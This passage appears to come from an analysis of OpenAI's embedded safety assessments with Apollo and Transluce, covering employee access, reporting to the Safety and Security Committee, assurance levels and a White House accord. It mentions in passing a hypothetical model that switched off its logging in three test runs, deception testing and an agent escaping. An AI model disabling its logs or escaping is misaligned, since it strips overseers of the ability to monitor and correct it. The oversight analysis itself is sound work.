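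These limits matter most for problems that few people know about. Suppose 400 employees do relevant work and five of them know that managers ignored a serious warning. An assessor who interviews 20 of the 400 at random has a 23 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company draws up the list of interviewees and leaves out all five, even by accident, the assessor will interview none of them.

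Suppose instead that any employee may approach the assessor in private, and that each of the five has a one in five chance of doing so. The chance that the assessor hears from at least one of them is then 67 per cent. If he must tell the company first, and this cuts each employee's chance of approaching him to one in twenty, the figure falls to 23 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that an assessor gains more from letting employees approach him in private than from a longer list of interviews.

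OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, and the ensuing dispute was partly about their outside contacts, which gives other employees reason to be cautious. An employee unsure what she could safely tell an assessor would be less likely to approach one if she knew the company would hear about it.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction makes sense because an employee may be mistaken, and a published rumour could damage the company unfairly. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell its readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But confirmation can take time, and the company would learn from the request which claims the assessors were pursuing.

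OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking its safety claims.

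OpenAI has secrets to protect, and an assessor who reads every Slack channel could learn how it trains its best models and later take a job with a rival. But OpenAI already manages this risk with its employees, and its protocols for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. It could let an assessor use a company computer to search only the messages about a single incident. Security is also a stronger reason to deny assessors copies of messages than to stop them from talking to an engineer.

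The three dismissed researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He has a dispute with OpenAI, but he seems to be right about access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also criticises the arrangements as insufficiently independent.

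### What OpenAI's directors will receive

Transluce has published the clearest terms for how an assessor's findings and concerns reach directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the complete, unredacted version of Transluce's findings. Disagreements over access, redactions or other conditions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the SSC. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can raise its concerns with the SSC directly.

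Directors will therefore see information that the public will not. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from the published report. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was used only internally. Apart from Transluce, the SSC may be the only group outside OpenAI's management and staff to read those results.

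Transluce has announced that the report will go to the committee, so the members would also notice if it did not arrive. Transluce does not say who will deliver it, but if an executive does, the members can ask Transluce for a copy and compare the two.

This comes fairly close to reporting directly to directors, but the committee is not Transluce's client. Transluce agreed the terms with the company, and the committee's announced role is to receive the findings and settle disputes. The right to contact the committee is in the rules on disagreements about the conditions of the work, so it might not clearly cover a frightening result halfway through. A sensible committee would want to hear about such a result anyway, and could tell Transluce so before the pilot begins.

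The findings will also arrive after the event. Six weeks from early December ends in mid-January 2027, and Transluce then has to write them up. Such a report can show directors that OpenAI's tests for deception miss certain kinds of behaviour, but they would still need someone to call the committee's chair on the day an agent escapes.

Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but OpenAI still approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Both sides intend a broader follow-up in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor who needs an invitation to continue has some reason to keep the company happy, even without a fee. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which can partly counter this pressure.

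Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo reports that OpenAI withheld the records of one training run on security grounds, a director who reads this can ask for the records herself. She would not have known to ask after the summer exercise with METR and Redwood unless someone had shown her the full report.

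In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI later made the same pledge. According to thezvi, Anthropic promised the evaluators the same access as employees. A full report could go to the directors and still not reach the trustees, so the contract would need to name both as recipients. The trustees would probably also need an hour with the evaluators, since few trustees could judge a long technical report on their own.

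### Assurance levels and the White House accord

Directors must decide how much to rely on an assessor's report. "Independent assessment" can describe a week with a finished model or a year inside the company, and a lay director may not know which details to ask about. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a scale for how far an assessment can be relied on in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, using secure access to non-public information.

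Brundage and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Higher levels require more access and less trust. At AAL-4, auditors would continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. The group recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

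Suppose, in the earlier hypothetical, that an executive gives an auditor the records of 97 test runs and leaves out the 3 in which the model switched off its log. An auditor at the lowest level might check the 97 carefully and report that the model behaved well. An auditor with access to the computers that ran the tests could count the runs herself and ask about the missing three. Both could truthfully tell the board that they had examined the test results.

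OpenAI's November projects seem closest to the bottom of this scale, though Apollo's four months and Transluce's access to internal models go beyond an ordinary pre-launch test. The projects are short, each covers an agreed subject, and OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see. The SSC would be unwise to treat a report that finds no problems as evidence that the whole company is safe. A director could usefully ask each assessor to state in writing what OpenAI could have hidden from it.

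The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives directors a more explicit role. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its November assessments support the commitments it made in the accord. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that disliked the results could stop complying.

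An external auditor would work well with a board committee if the committee hired the auditor, set the fee and received the report unedited by managers. If executives did the hiring, the committee could receive a polished summary of work whose scope it had no part in choosing. OpenAI also has to decide which directors should oversee the auditor. The Group's directors are closer to the business, but the SSC has the stronger claim because it can halt a release.

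OpenAI could give the SSC this role by contract, without waiting for a law. The committee would choose the audit firm and agree the questions with it, and managers would comment on the findings in a separate document. The firm could interview any employee in private and call the chair at any time. OpenAI would still pay the firm, but only the committee could end the contract. Managers would have some fair objections, mostly about secrecy and cost. The committee would also need staff to deal with the auditors between meetings.
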